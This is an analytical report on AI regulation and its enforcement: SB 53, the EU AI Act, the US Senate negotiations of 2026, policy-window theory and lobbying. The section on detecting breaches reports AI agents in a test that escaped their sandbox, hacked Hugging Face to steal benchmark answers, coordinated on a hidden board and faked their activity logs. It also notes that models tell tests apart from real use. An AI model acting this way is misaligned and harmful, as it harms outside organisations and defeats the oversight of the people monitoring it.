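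### What inspections, fines and publicity achieve

Regulators tend to inspect the companies with the worst records, which makes it hard to measure whether inspections work. California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the agency had not picked. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell by 26%.

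The comparison probably understates what enforcement achieves overall. Managers at the comparison workplaces also knew that an inspector might come, so the difference leaves out any care they took for that reason. Inspectors also point out hazards that managers have missed, and some of the improvement may have come from this rather than from fear of a fine.

Fining one company can improve compliance at others. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. After a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills was almost as strong as on the fined mill, apparently because they saw that the regulator was willing to use its powers. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Compliance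 was already high, so the drop in violations was not large in absolute terms.

Publicity can have a similar effect. In 2009 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces whose penalties exceeded a set amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson compared what happened around workplaces just above and just below that amount. The press releases led other workplaces to comply better and have fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

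Publicity may work well alongside fines but poorly in place of them. This could explain why Shimshack and Ward's result for non-monetary sanctions seems to conflict with Johnson's, since the press releases Johnson studied announced large financial penalties.

The effects of a first fine and of publicity seem likely to carry over to AI, because journalists and competitors closely watch the few frontier developers. A $1 million penalty would hardly affect OpenAI's finances, but it would show every developer that California was prepared to sue. It might also worry customers and investors much more than the amount suggests. But with so few companies, a regulator has few chances to build a reputation, and losing its first case could badly damage that reputation.

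### Detecting breaches at an AI company

A workplace inspector can see that a machine has no guard. American paper mills measure their own discharges and regularly report them to regulators, so regulators already knew about most violations in the industry Shimshack and Ward studied. AI regulators have no equivalent measurement of whether a safeguard works.

Some breaches are easy to see, such as a company's failure to publish a framework. Checking whether it reported an incident on time usually requires a victim, an employee or access to the company's records, and checking whether its safeguards work requires technical tests that a model may defeat. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential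 Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this problem. Rost hypothesizes more broadly that disclosure works less well as systems become more capable than their overseers, based on one person's ratings of six arrangements.

OpenAI's largest known incident shows how much a regulator may depend on the company. In the summer of 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test exploited a software flaw to reach the internet, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, which could have misled even an inspector with access to those logs.

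The public learned the details from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate. OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities earlier, in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. A regulator that can demand documents doesn't need to accept such terms, and this power may matter more than a larger fine.

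Employees can also reveal what companies hide, if they aren't too frightened to speak. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball relays a report that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators. One of them said they had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Whoever was right, the firings may make other employees less willing to talk to an auditor. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but legislators removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed.

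A law that requires companies to report their own incidents may not get them to do so, because a report can lead to lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity. If a company expects these to cost $20 million, a maximum penalty of $1 million for staying silent gives it little reason to report. It will report mainly if it thinks that the incident will come out anyway and that the public will punish a cover-up. The EU's code of practice tries to make reporting less costly by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

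### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and normally gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office said the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The law covers a narrow set of incidents, such as those involving death or injury, or dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

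California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had other ways to investigate. He announced a formal investigation of the hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The announcement refers generally to companies' compliance with California laws and doesn't name SB 53 as its basis. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had announced a subpoena over the same hack on 24 August. There appears to have been no lawsuit or penalty under SB 53 by early December.

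The absence of fines in a law's first year is weak evidence of a problem, since cases take time and companies may have complied. SB 53's failure to cover the hack is more worrying because the law is largely meant to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the means to verify their claims. It says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. If the Office of Emergency Services is right about the threshold, the reporting rule did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the hack.

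The EU's law went further. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to an earlier Euractiv report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Act's duties on general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. The Commission says its AI Office used that year to receive information from developers and discuss technical compliance with them, and that most of the relevant companies signed the code of practice. These companies signed knowing when fines would become possible, much as the threat-of-law model from environmental economics would predict.

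On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, says the AI Office had previously been very cooperative and now expects companies to have their documents ready. Developers of the models that pose the greatest risks received extra questions. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could help it detect violations.

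The EU's information requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright, and went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 1 September, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying the Commission was ready to do whatever was needed to make companies meet their obligations. By early December, however, it had not announced a fine against any of the companies that received requests.

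The Commission has options between asking questions and imposing a fine. An EU regulation published on EUR-Lex, the official legal database, lets it inspect source code and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, if a company offers to address a risk, the Commission can also make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable without a new statute, although the company still has some influence over what it promises.

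No country or state has yet tested whether a large fine changes how a frontier developer handles safety. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* compares with those of California and New York.

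### Careful companies and careless rivals

Partial enforcement could leave careful companies worse off, because they obey the law simply because it is the law, while careless rivals ignore it and rarely face penalties. Whether this happens depends on how much the law requires beyond what careful companies already do.

Suppose a careful company spends $10 million a year on safety tests and a careless rival spends nothing. A new law requires tests that cost $15 million a year. The careful company obeys and the rival doesn't, so the difference in their spending rises from $10 million to $15 million. Penalties averaging more than $5 million a year would make the rival's advantage smaller than it was before the law, but anything less would let it grow.

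A rival that earns $50 billion a year and has a 10% chance of the maximum European fine would pay $150 million on average, far more than it saved. A rival that earns $1 billion would pay $3 million on average, so the law would increase its advantage. With a maximum fine of $1 million and the same 10% chance, a rival of any size would pay only $100,000 on average. The objection therefore holds for expensive rules with small penalties, and for smaller companies that an enforcer seldom catches.

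The objection that compliance costs put careful companies at a disadvantage is much weaker against SB 53 as it stands. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, so careful developers were already doing much of what the law requires. Anthropic supported the bill. Even if a careful company spends a few hundred thousand dollars more on compliance than its rivals do, that won't decide who leads the industry.

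Levine, Toffel and Johnson's study also offers some evidence against the objection. Although the inspected workplaces competed with uninspected ones, the researchers found no sign that they lost jobs or sales or were more likely to close. However, a machine guard costs far less than delaying a new AI model by a month, so this is only weak evidence about the most demanding rules.

A law can also reach some foreign rivals. The EU's rules apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based, so the Commission could send requests to companies in Asia and the United States. A foreign company can avoid the rules by not selling in Europe, but it then loses European customers, so it may gain little advantage over a careful company that does sell there.

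Some foreign rivals are also regulated at home. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that China requires many public-facing generative AI services to register and pass a security assessment before release. These rules mostly concern content and security rather than catastrophic risk, so a Chinese developer may face a considerable legal burden without taking the precautions that a frontier safety law is meant to ensure. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, but those are voluntary.

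The objection is hardest to answer when a foreign developer gives its model away. The developer may have no local sales to lose and no local assets to pay a fine from, and no regulator can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has said that "the genie is out of the bottle" for such models. A strict national law could still make the companies it reaches safer, but it would do little about this source of risk. The companies that complied would also have to compete with a free product that doesn't meet the same standard.

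## How political attention decides when a law can pass

Enforcement only helps once a legislature has passed a law, and legislatures pass very few bills. In the US Congress of 2023–24, members introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and 274 of them, fewer than 2%, became law. This figure slightly understates a bill's chances, because Congress often folds the text of one bill into another. Sponsors also introduce many symbolic bills that they never expect to pass. Even so, a typical AI bill starts with a low chance of adoption, before any company has lobbied against it.

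Limited Senate time is one reason a bill needs political attention to pass. Most legislation in the Senate needs 60 of the 100 votes, and a minority can use up days of debate on a single bill, so the leaders pick a few bills to spend those days on. A senator can also ask the chamber to pass a bill by unanimous consent, which takes minutes, but a single objection stops it. An AI bill therefore has to seem more urgent than the budget and everything else waiting, or have no senator who objects to it.

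### Policy windows and the issue-attention cycle

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that a major policy change needs three things at once: a problem that people in power take seriously, a workable proposal, and political conditions that favour action. These mostly develop separately, so specialists may refine a proposal for years while nobody in power cares about the problem. A disaster or an election can open what Kingdon called a policy window, a short period when all three are present.

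Windows for passing a law close partly because the public loses interest. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), by the economist Anthony Downs, describes this as part of an "issue-attention cycle". Experts worry about a problem long before the public notices it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who at first feel confident that it can be fixed. Their enthusiasm fades as they learn what a solution would cost, and eventually another issue replaces it, even if the problem hasn't improved. Downs thought that agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually outlive it.

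That last point favours legislation, because a statute needs a lot of attention for a few months and then stays in force until it is repealed. A voluntary standard needs continuing attention, because companies have less reason to keep it once the threat of a law fades.

By 2026, AI had already been through one cycle of political attention. In May 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Senator Richard Durbin told a hearing that he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them (Roll Call, 2023). The following month, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, promised "exceedingly ambitious" bipartisan legislation and said the government must act quickly, according to *Top Democrat Chuck Schumer calls A.I. a ‘moment of revolution’* (Jalonick, 2023). More than three years later, Congress still had not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI.

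### The Senate talks of September 2026

Political attention returned in the summer of 2026, after AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other organisations, including Hugging Face. In early September, while Congress was still on its summer break, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) cited sources who said that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Thune, the majority leader, and Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, controlled much of the bill's path to a vote.

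The senators were discussing rules much stricter than California's SB 53. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described a "duty of care" that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might also get the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

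Congress had very little time to pass an AI bill before the midterm elections on 3 November. Rozen noted that the House planned to sit for one week before then, and the Senate for about three. Before the August break, Cruz had cancelled a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Stan (2026) says in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that Cruz wanted to focus on child safety legislation instead. Senator Rick Scott listed Congress's unfinished business, including election security and a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

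On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that "The AI policy window is open, for now." A week later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, called the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy told them that Congress certainly could not pass an AI bill before the elections, and likely could not in the "lame duck" session before the new Congress took over. He still planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring companies to build an AI "kill switch" that they, rather than the government, would control.

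In Kingdon's terms, the window was probably never fully open. Senators of both parties recognised a problem, and several proposals existed. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump was calling the issue a "hoax" and that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, thought companies could "self-police". Thune wasn't sure his own bill would gain support. Several Republican senators said their party didn't discuss AI regulation in depth at its policy lunch that week.

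Unusually, the industry itself was asking for rules. In *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, had never seen an industry do this in his career. Durbin said much the same in 2023, so such requests evidently aren't enough to get a law passed. A company can also sincerely want regulation while opposing most of the proposed bills.

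Senators disagreed about the bill's content as well. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who was not one of the negotiators, wanted government scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models, whereas Cruz talked of a role for "independent judges". The negotiators also had to decide how far the bill should override state laws. On 11 September, one day after reporting growing momentum, Gold (2026) predicted difficulties in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*.

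By 29 September the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. On the same day, six companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which may have given hesitant legislators another reason to wait.

On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would require safety testing before developers release new models. Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner says AI safety can't wait* that he had first planned to seek its passage on 24 September. According to Warner's office, Cruz objected, and that was enough to stop the bill. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed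 the Senate (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

A single objection blocks unanimous consent, so Cruz's objection is little evidence of how many senators opposed Warner's bill. Even if the Senate had passed the bill, the House would still have had to pass it and the president to sign it. The episode illustrates why unanimous consent is a poor way to pass a demanding standard, since a bill strict enough to worry any major company will probably worry at least one senator.

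Warner had earlier said of Congress, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." The Hugging Face hack alarmed specialists and many politicians, but it killed nobody and most voters would not have noticed its effects. It was a much smaller shock than the start of the COVID pandemic or the attack on the Capitol. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, points out that the Congress that followed those two events passed the last group of large bipartisan laws, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns.

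### After the November election

An election can give a bill a chance to pass by changing who schedules the votes. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, and three days later Claims Journal published *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027.

The new majority can bring an AI bill to the floor, but it can't pass one alone. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). If all 56 voted for a bill, it would still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which in a full Senate means 67 votes, including 11 Republicans. Chris Van Hollen had argued for adjusting the 60-vote rule, according to *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership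 team* (Stanton, 2026), but a change looks less likely since he lost the leadership race to Schumer.

Democrats also disagree with each other. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping rules. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Cantwell, who may chair the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October, three months before the new Congress. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology set standards for frontier models, government and outside testers check models continuously, and independent auditors confirm that companies comply. But Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the framework contains no legislative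 text and that, according to an aide, penalties would be decided in later discussions. Cantwell still had to settle how the standards would bind companies.

Lawmakers also disagree about which committee should work on AI. Hickenlooper wants the Senate to consider a select committee on AI, and the Office of Senator Gallego has also urged this. Van Hollen proposed a joint committee of both chambers, with existing committees continuing their oversight (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). In the House, Ted Lieu privately suggested a select committee to Democratic leaders before the election.

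A special committee could keep attention on AI after the public has moved on, and Hickenlooper makes roughly this case in his letter. However, many select committees can investigate but cannot send bills to the floor. If the new committee were one of these, the Commerce Committee could still block a bill it disliked. Setting up the committee would also use some of the months when a bill is most likely to pass.

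The choice of committee partly depends on which department would enforce the law. A bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan gives responsibility to the Commerce Department. One by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal has the Energy Department test models, and Lieu's bill lets the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Different committees oversee these departments, and each committee has a reason to prefer a bill that gives authority to the department it oversees.

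AI can also take up a lot of political attention without any of it going to frontier safety. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks planned investigations, including those into Nvidia, data centres, surveillance and Elon Musk's companies. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reported that Democrats thought the speed of AI development demanded action. Three days later, the headline of PBS News' *Schumer says Democrats will launch new majority with bills on stock trading* (2026) also named healthcare and tariffs as subjects of the first bills. It didn't mention AI safety, though that may follow soon after.

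### Britain's promised bill

Britain shows that a government can control the legislature and still not pass a law it promised. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and won a very large majority in July 2024. In that month's King's Speech, which sets out plans for new laws, the government said it would seek appropriate legislation. Ministers largely decide what the House of Commons debates, and a minority there cannot require a bill to win a supermajority, as a minority in the US Senate can by forcing a 60-vote threshold.

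A year later ministers had still not published a bill. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year while ministers prepared a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

A large majority raises the chance of passing a bill only if ministers want to spend time on it. Adding copyright to the bill on frontier AI may have made sense, since artists and publishers were demanding action. But it also tied rules for a handful of developers to a dispute involving whole industries, which was likely to delay those rules.

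### Two laws that followed disasters

In 1933, supporters of stricter drug regulation introduced a bill in the US Senate to replace a weak law from 1906. Manufacturers fought it, and after more than four years it still had not become law. In the autumn of 1937, a Tennessee company sold the drug sulfanilamide dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested whether the liquid was toxic, and no law required it to. The government could seize the product only because its label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

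Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. The deaths revived the old bill and also led Congress to require companies to show the government evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. Legislators had been unwilling to pass a milder bill for years, but they passed this stricter one within months, so the standard became both more useful and more feasible.

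Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 only after two accounting scandals. The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. The House passed a fairly mild bill the following April, and a stronger one by Senator Paul Sarbanes left committee on 18 June, but it was uncertain whether it would pass. A week later the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to misstating its accounts by $3.8 billion. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97–0 on 15 July, and President Bush signed the final law on 30 July. It created a new regulator for auditors, barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts.

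In both cases, supporters had a bill under way before the decisive shock, which fits Kingdon's theory. The harm was also easy to connect with the remedy. For example, a company had sold an untested drug, so Congress required testing. These two cases can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is to produce a law, because people remember the disasters that did.

### Romano and Coffee on crisis laws

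The law professor Roberta Romano worried that Congress had passed Sarbanes-Oxley too quickly. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she compared several of the law's main requirements with existing research on whether such measures worked. Most studies, for example, had found no sign that companies got worse audits when their auditors also sold them consulting. Few members of Congress wanted to vote against reform during a scandal, and Romano argued that Congress had adopted existing proposals with little debate about whether they addressed what had gone wrong.

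In later work she extended the argument to financial regulation in general. Legislators act in a crisis, when they know least about its causes, and the resulting laws are hard to repeal. She proposed sunset clauses, under which a law expires after a few years unless the legislature renews it. Legislators would then have to reconsider the law when they were calmer and knew more.

John Coffee, another law professor, replied in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that investors are numerous, badly organised and individually have little at stake, while the financial industry is well organised and has a great deal at stake. The industry therefore wins in ordinary times. Only a crisis makes the public angry enough for reformers to beat it, so a reformer who waits for calm will probably get nothing. With a sunset clause, the industry would only have to block the law's renewal after the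 public had stopped watching.

Romano and Coffee largely agree about when strict laws pass. They disagree about whether it is worse to keep a bad law for too long or to lose a good one. The record of Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't settle this. John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They found that compliance had been expensive, especially for smaller companies, but that costs had fallen over time. Financial reporting seemed to have improved, though the evidence that the law caused this was weak.

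Coffee's account of the politics seems right for frontier AI, where a few very rich companies face a public whose members each have little reason to follow the details of a bill. But Romano's worry about ignorance also applies more strongly to AI than it did to accounting, because legislators know less about how to make an AI model safe than about how to audit a company.

A scheduled review might address much of Romano's concern without the risk that Coffee describes. The statute could require an independent assessment every two years and let a regulator update the technical rules, while the basic duties stayed in force unless Congress voted to remove them. Companies that wanted to weaken the law would then have to win a vote instead of just blocking its renewal. The danger is that nobody would act on an assessment that found the law was working badly, and Romano would probably object that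 this lets bad laws survive.

### The cost of delay

METR reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The growth during a delay is therefore

growth = 2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)

The best public models could handle tasks of up to about 27 hours when METR reported. If the trend continues, as the table assumes, that length will double five times during eighteen months of drafting, a 32-fold increase.

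| Delay | Doublings | Growth in task length | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3 times | 86 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 272 hours |
| 18 months | 5 | 32 times | 864 hours |
| 24 months | 6.7 | 102 times | 2,740 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 864 hours is about five months of work. Legislators who began drafting a law for models that could do three days' work would end up regulating models that could do five months' work. Any grace period adds to the delay. At this rate, the amount of work models can do would grow tenfold during the European Union's one-year wait before it could enforce its duties on general-purpose models.

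These figures are rough. METR's tasks mostly involve software, and a model that can do tasks 32 times as long is not necessarily 32 times as dangerous. The trend could also slow. But even if the doubling time were seven months, the length of tasks models can do would still grow about sixfold in 18 months, which is a lot of change for one bill to deal with.

Suppose, though, that the risk a law would prevent each month does rise in proportion to task length. Then about 52% of the risk during an 18-month delay falls in the last 3.6 months, so shortening the delay by a fifth would avoid about half of that risk. If the monthly risk stayed constant, the same change would avoid only a fifth. The added risk from a few extra months of drafting therefore depends heavily on whether danger grows with capability.

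Delay can also make a law less useful once it passes. A rule that names particular tests or a particular amount of computing power may not cover the models that matter by then. A general duty to prevent catastrophic harm goes out of date more slowly, but it leaves regulators and courts to work out more of what the law requires.

### Drafting before the crisis

Legislators can shorten the delay by doing most of the work before a shock. The strict law from the earlier example is worth 40 points if it passes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an even chance of a window opening in the next two years. A finished bill has a 40% chance of passing in that window, and a bill started after the shock has a 10% chance. Preparation then raises the overall chance of passing from 5% to 20%, which is worth 6 points. Drafting a bill costs little compared with campaigning to pass it, so preparation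 could be worthwhile even if windows were much rarer.

Congress had some finished drafts in 2026. Solender reports that the September warnings revived interest in existing bills, including Lieu's kill-switch proposal. Thune and Klobuchar were building on a bill they had got through committee in the previous Congress. None of these efforts produced a law that autumn, because Congress had not agreed on who would test models or whether to override state laws, and the president was not willing to sign. Supporters who want to be ready therefore need to write the text and also settle disputes in advance, which is hard without pressure to compromise.

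A bill drafted before a crisis can also address a different threat from the one that ends up worrying voters. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Reed, presented an earlier plan for frontier models, which aimed to stop foreign adversaries and other bad actors from misusing AI. In the incidents of 2026, AI agents hacked other organisations without anyone telling them to. Cruz was still describing his bill that September as a response to biological and nuclear threats. Those threats may well be more serious, but a bill about them does little to address voters' worries about escaped agents. Cantwell's October framework, written after the incidents, explicitly covers agents that escape their test environments.

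This is a version of Romano's complaint about ideas that happen to be lying around. Supporters can reduce the problem by testing their drafts against several possible incidents, such as a stolen model, a biological attack and an escaped agent, and checking what each clause would have required beforehand. They could also publish the draft early enough for companies and critics to find its mistakes. This would give opponents more time to organise, but that probably matters less if they already know the bill is coming.

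Legislators could go further and pass a conditional law before any disaster. Its strictest duties would apply only once models reached specified capabilities, or after a specified kind of incident. Companies might oppose it less because the costs would come later, if at all. Congress also wouldn't need a second window of political attention to impose those duties. Much would depend on who decided whether the condition had been met, because developers who ran the tests themselves would have a strong reason not to find the capability that triggered the strictest duties.

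## How bills are weakened or strengthened before they pass

A bill that is ready when a policy window opens still has to get past gatekeepers, people who can block it and can demand changes in return for letting it through. In California, it needs the approval of committees and a majority in both houses, and then the governor's signature.

Suppose a bill faces four gatekeepers who decide independently, and each has a 70% chance of approving it. The chance that all four approve is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If a weaker version raised each chance to 85%, the overall chance would be 52%. On average, the sponsor would gain from the change if the weaker bill kept at least 46% of the original's protective effect.

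Gatekeepers usually ask for concessions one at a time. Suppose each of four gatekeepers is 70% likely to approve a bill, but 90% likely if the sponsor gives up a fifth of the bill's remaining effect. Each deal slightly raises the bill's expected value, because 0.9 × 0.8 is a little more than 0.7. After four deals, the bill has a 66% chance of passing and its expected value has risen by about an eighth, but if it passes, it will have only 41% of the protective effect the sponsor originally proposed.

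Real gatekeepers influence each other. If all four would make the same decision, the overall chance stays at 70% and the sponsor has much less reason to concede anything. A governor who decides last has particularly strong leverage, because the sponsor has already done the political work and may get nothing for it. Gatekeepers can also demand a stricter bill, as happened in Europe.

### Why companies often out-organise the public

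John Coffee's account of financial reform, in which a well-organised industry beats scattered investors, applies a theory from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that large groups organise badly because each member benefits from a campaign whether or not they help with it, while small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily.

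For example, suppose a safety law would cost five companies $100 million each and be worth $20 to each of 40 million residents. The law's total benefit of $800 million would exceed its total cost of $500 million. But each company would pay a team of lobbyists to stop it, while hardly any resident would give up an afternoon to defend a $20 benefit.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. Part of his evidence was that in the 1930s, American states where farmers owned more trucks set looser truck weight limits. On this theory, a large AI company might support a law that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. Recent state laws reduce this concern by using revenue thresholds to exempt small companies from most duties.

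Money doesn't reliably buy new policies. Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found little relation between a side's resources and whether it won. The side defending existing policy usually won, which still favors companies that oppose new AI laws.

There is less research on AI lobbying. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned companies' influence over which issues get attention, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. These are experts' impressions, so they can't show how much lobbying changed any law. Successive versions of a bill are better evidence, though they rarely show who asked for each change.

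### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The 20 March version required a developer to determine, before training a very large model, whether it could rule out certain dangerous capabilities. If the developer ruled them out, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury. If it couldn't, it had to put safeguards in place before training, including a way to shut the model down.

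Industry groups called California's SB 1047 unworkable. They said developers can't test a model before training it, so the bill would stop them from training frontier models at all. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee replied in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, that the groups had misread the bill, and that a developer that couldn't yet show its model was safe could still train it with the required safeguards.

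The committee's staff had more sympathy for another complaint, about the bill's requirement that developers follow all "covered guidance", which included industry best practices and the standards of unnamed bodies. They thought the language was arguably too vague, and Wiener agreed to keep working on it.

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), no longer required a safety finding before training or the publication of uniform prices, which had little to do with catastrophic risk. Developers now had to consider outside guidance rather than follow all of it. But the audit requirement was stricter. The March version had called for audits "as appropriate", while the final version required an independent audit every year from 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, had asked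 for stronger auditing, and the committee's staff had also suggested it.

Anthropic had wanted bigger changes. Its letter, quoted in LessWrong's *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, proposed holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of prescribing precautions in advance. Legislators kept the prescribed precautions, but Anthropic still told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi.

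Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but said regulation should be based on better evidence about how AI systems were developing. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The version of SB 53 that the state Senate passed 37–0 in May 2025 only protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. In June, an expert group that Newsom had set up after the veto published its report, and Wiener then added requirements that developers publish their safety plans and report incidents.

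In July an Assembly committee strengthened the bill again. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own plans. The audits would start in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

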